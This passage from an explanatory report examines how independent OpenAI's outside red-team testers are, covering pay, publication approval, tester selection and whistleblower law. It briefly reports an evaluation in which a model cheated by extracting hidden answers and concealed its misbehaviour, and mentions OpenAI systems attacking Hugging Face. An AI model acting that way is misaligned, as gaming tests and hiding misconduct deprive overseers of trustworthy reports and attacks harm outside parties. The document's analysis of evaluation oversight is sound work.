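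Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), rule out redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable". The published wording of the 2025 supplier clause has no such limit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions of its work, whereas the 2025 secrecy clause made the terms confidential.

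Transluce's terms are stricter than the 2025 excerpts for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish any results about these models, whereas a supplier under the excerpted terms could ask for permission. OpenAI has not announced corresponding changes for network members.

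## What outside critics say about testers' independence, and OpenAI's replies

Few critics mention the network by name. The main exception is *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. It classed the network's projects as "second-party" evaluations, which the developer authorises and arranges, and reserved "third-party" for testing that is fully independent of the developer. By that standard, even the organisations OpenAI calls third-party assessors are second parties when they test an unreleased model, because they need OpenAI's permission to access it.

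Most other critics write about company-run testing in general. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents under its own agreements with developers. These accounts apply to network members only where the terms are similar. OpenAI has seldom answered critics directly, so its side comes mostly from its posts and the 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues.

### Payment by the company under test

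A tester who hopes for another invitation has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. Under the network's terms, OpenAI pays for time rather than results, which removes any direct reward for a clean report, but testers may still want to be invited back. The fee probably matters much more to a commercial tester such as Haize Labs than to a professor who spends ten hours a year on the network.

Leonard Tang, chief executive of Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that he co-founded the company partly because nobody could take the leading AI developers at their word about safety. He said testing needed someone "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Yet Haize Labs' customers included OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Having several customers makes a firm less dependent on each one, but they would all prefer a favourable result. Nothing suggests that Haize Labs softened its findings, and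 nobody has shown that payment changed what a network member reported.

In its November 2025 post on third-party assessors, OpenAI argued that outside assessment must be "well-funded and sustainable", and gave this as its reason for offering all assessors compensation. Paying testers is also fairer, as the Sora artists' complaint about free labour showed. Unpaid testing would favour people with a secure salary elsewhere, which would work against the network's aim of recruiting widely.

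Nor does working for nothing guarantee independence, as the unpaid Labenz's worry about his relationship with OpenAI showed.

METR has gone furthest in refusing AI companies' money. It reports that it has never accepted funding from them, and it does not take donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A well-known organisation can therefore do without the companies' money, but an individual tester, such as a biologist with ten hours to spare, cannot raise donations to cover that time.

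METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in what it describes as a significant amount. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses risks at several AI companies, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with them and that this influenced the design of the process. Its example was a "silent exit option", apparently a way for a company to withdraw without publicity. METR's need for access, rather than a fee, affected how it worked.

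Readers could better judge whether payment affects testers' independence if OpenAI published the amounts. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, noted that OpenAI had named the outside assessors of its o3 model but had not disclosed the terms of the analysis or any payments. The report's short example of a sufficient answer named the evaluator, explained who controlled publication, and stated that no money had changed hands. OpenAI has since published some contract terms, but no payment amounts.

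### Control of publication

Prior approval can affect what the public learns even if OpenAI never tells a tester what to conclude. Suppose five testers write honest reports on the same model, three reassuring and two worrying. OpenAI approves the reassuring reports within a week but asks for more time on the other two because they describe attacks that still work. One of those two testers gives up waiting, so the public sees four reports, three of them reassuring. Testers who expect a long review may also leave out awkward findings or not write at all.

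There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its approval power this way. The fullest public account of a review comes from METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was done under an NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would leave METR's judgements about risk alone. METR reported that it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review.

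In this case, OpenAI approved the summary even though its findings were embarrassing. METR had caught the model cheating, for example by extracting hidden answers, more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It also noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

But METR warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and advised them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI also had to approve the post in which METR described the review, so the reassurance is not independent of that review. The account is more believable because OpenAI allowed METR to publish the warning.

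METR's position has improved since its first tests. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which carried out the preliminary check of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots, all under NDA, in which the team had no right or responsibility to report its findings outside the companies.

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR sent companies a draft a week before publication as notice and did not ask for their approval. Redactions still removed some interesting supporting details and were not always noted in the text. Their demonstrated effect was on the evidence the public could read rather than on the conclusions.

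Assessors also restrain themselves. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions help METR keep its access, but they also mean that someone who learns something worrying may stay silent even if no company objects.

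*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red teaming exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4. All six found problematic behaviour, but specific examples were published from only three. The GPT-4 exercise was one of the three, although OpenAI did not release the full set of attacks. One exercise, on an early Anthropic model, produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks.

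Organisers usually disclosed costs when they hired crowdworkers, but not when they used experts. Feffer and colleagues argued that this makes it harder for outsiders to organise similar tests, since they cannot tell what one would cost. The cost of the network's testing is also undisclosed.

The sample is small and was not meant to be representative. Feffer and colleagues found the exercises by searching public reports and news stories, so they could not have included tests that companies kept entirely secret. The true rate of disclosure is therefore probably lower than one in two. The study also does not assess the network's terms, and it predates most of the network's known projects.

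None of the six exercises led a company to cancel a release. This could mean that the companies fixed the problems well enough, or that red teaming has little influence on launch decisions. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether fixes had worked, because companies published few details about them. They suggested that outside testers may be more willing than employees to recommend stopping a release, but usually lack the power to stop one.

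OpenAI defends secrecy mainly on the grounds that disclosure could help attackers, and Feffer and colleagues accepted this as a real reason for caution. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. The argument about attackers is strongest for detailed instructions that still work. It is much weaker for facts such as a project's cost or the risks that nobody tested, both of which Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to disclose.

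OpenAI has shown it can publish disagreements with outsiders without revealing how to attack its models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated worst-case misuse. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI has not promised Network members similar treatment.

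### Selection by the company

Harrington and Vermeulen described AI developers as gatekeepers. A developer that decides who gets access can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. They credited OpenAI with using the network to recruit testers from more countries and fields after the narrow selection for GPT-4, but OpenAI still chooses the testers.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) does not discuss the network, but it raises a related objection about timing. Companies often bring in red teams after building a system, when it is too late to question its design or whether it should have been built. A chemist who joins a month before launch can find a dangerous answer but is unlikely to change the plan for the product.

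In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting people who test models without a company's invitation. They argued that company access programmes are "an inadequate substitute" for independent access because they represent too few communities, have too little funding and are not independent of corporate incentives. This criticism was of programmes through which researchers apply for access to models, not specifically of the network. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Longpre and colleagues also reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into the company's programmes.

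Researchers who test models outside such programmes risk losing their accounts, because a safety test can look exactly like an attack when both involve asking for forbidden content. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that Longpre and colleagues had found such suspensions at OpenAI and three other developers, although enforcement seemed to be rare overall. Researchers could also be sued or prosecuted under US anti-hacking law. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a policy brief on the same findings, describes a choice between waiting for an access programme that may not reply and testing anyway at the risk of losing the account.

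Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least give them a proper appeal. Researchers could register their plans in advance so that the company can check a suspicious account against them. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. According to the summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the protection would apply even when the research exposes a company to criticism.

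This would let a critic whom OpenAI stopped inviting keep testing public models. It would not give anyone access to a model before release, so Labenz would still have lost access to early GPT-4. His removal is the only publicly documented case of OpenAI dropping a tester, and he reported that the reason was his contact with outsiders, not his findings.

Another option is for someone outside OpenAI to choose the testers. OpenAI has already funded research in roughly this way. Harrington and Vermeulen reported that it donated $1.25 million in model credits to a US government pilot for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. Researchers applied to the National Science Foundation, a public funding agency, not OpenAI. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers set up an independently run programme that would also offer deeper access to models. A similar arrangement for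 red teaming would let OpenAI keep paying testers without choosing them, though it would have to trust the agency to keep unreleased models secret.

In the 2023 call, OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside governance, such as third-party audits. In the white paper, Ahmad and colleagues argued that independent experts reduce conflicts of interest. The two claims are compatible if the experts are being compared with OpenAI's own employees. An outside chemist has less of a conflict than an employee because the chemist's career does not depend on the launch. Some conflict remains because OpenAI still chooses the chemist, pays the fee and decides which findings to publish, and an audit would be needed to cover it.

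OpenAI's third-party assessors can only partly make up for the network's lack of independence if OpenAI must approve what they publish about an unreleased model.

Ahmad and colleagues came close to the critics' position. They wrote that red teaming must be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. They cited Feffer and colleagues' study and thanked Michael Feffer for his feedback. But they did not propose who should set the thresholds, and in the ChatGPT agent project, OpenAI's staff made the final decision on which findings counted as failures.

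OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, recommends that outside evaluators state exactly what claim they are testing, which version of the system they used, how much computing power they allowed it, and how they checked for misleading results. OpenAI also asks those who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent.

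The guidance in OpenAI's playbook tends to make the tests harder on OpenAI, although a company that guides its examiners' methods invites suspicion. A weak set-up can hide a dangerous ability, and the playbook cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%. The more serious weakness is that the playbook has no recommendations on disclosing payment, publication approval or who selected the evaluator, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice without telling readers that OpenAI had paid for the report and approved its publication.

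### Warnings to regulators and the public

Labenz's experience shows that a tester can come to believe that OpenAI is about to release something dangerous and that its staff are not listening. This may not happen often, since most of the four testers who spoke to Sherwood News said that OpenAI listened and made changes. What protects a tester in that position who wants to warn someone outside OpenAI?

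California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, prohibits developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. As enacted, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not mention outside contractors. SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. OpenAI's published agreements call some paid assessors "suppliers", which suggests it does not regard them as employees. If it treats network members the same way, they probably cannot rely on SB 53.

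The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, gives contractors limited protection. Contractors, like anyone else, cannot be held liable under trade secret law for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But OpenAI might still argue that a tester who did this had broken a contract.

The requirement of a suspected violation is a bigger obstacle. A model that gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen may be dangerous even if OpenAI has broken no law. A network member who reported that danger would have much weaker protection than an employee covered by SB 53. Neither law gives a tester a general right to go to the press.

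OpenAI's published terms for the network do not include a channel for concerns that a project team has dismissed, or specify whether OpenAI's internal policy on raising concerns applies to members. Members can report a problem to the staff running the project. They can also use OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that OpenAI has chosen to include, and the reports still go to OpenAI. Network members have no known equivalent of Transluce's route to a board committee.

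Organisations can also speak to lawmakers more easily than individuals can. METR announced that its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. That incident was already public, so the testimony does not show whether an outside tester could safely tell the Senate about a danger known only to the tester and OpenAI.
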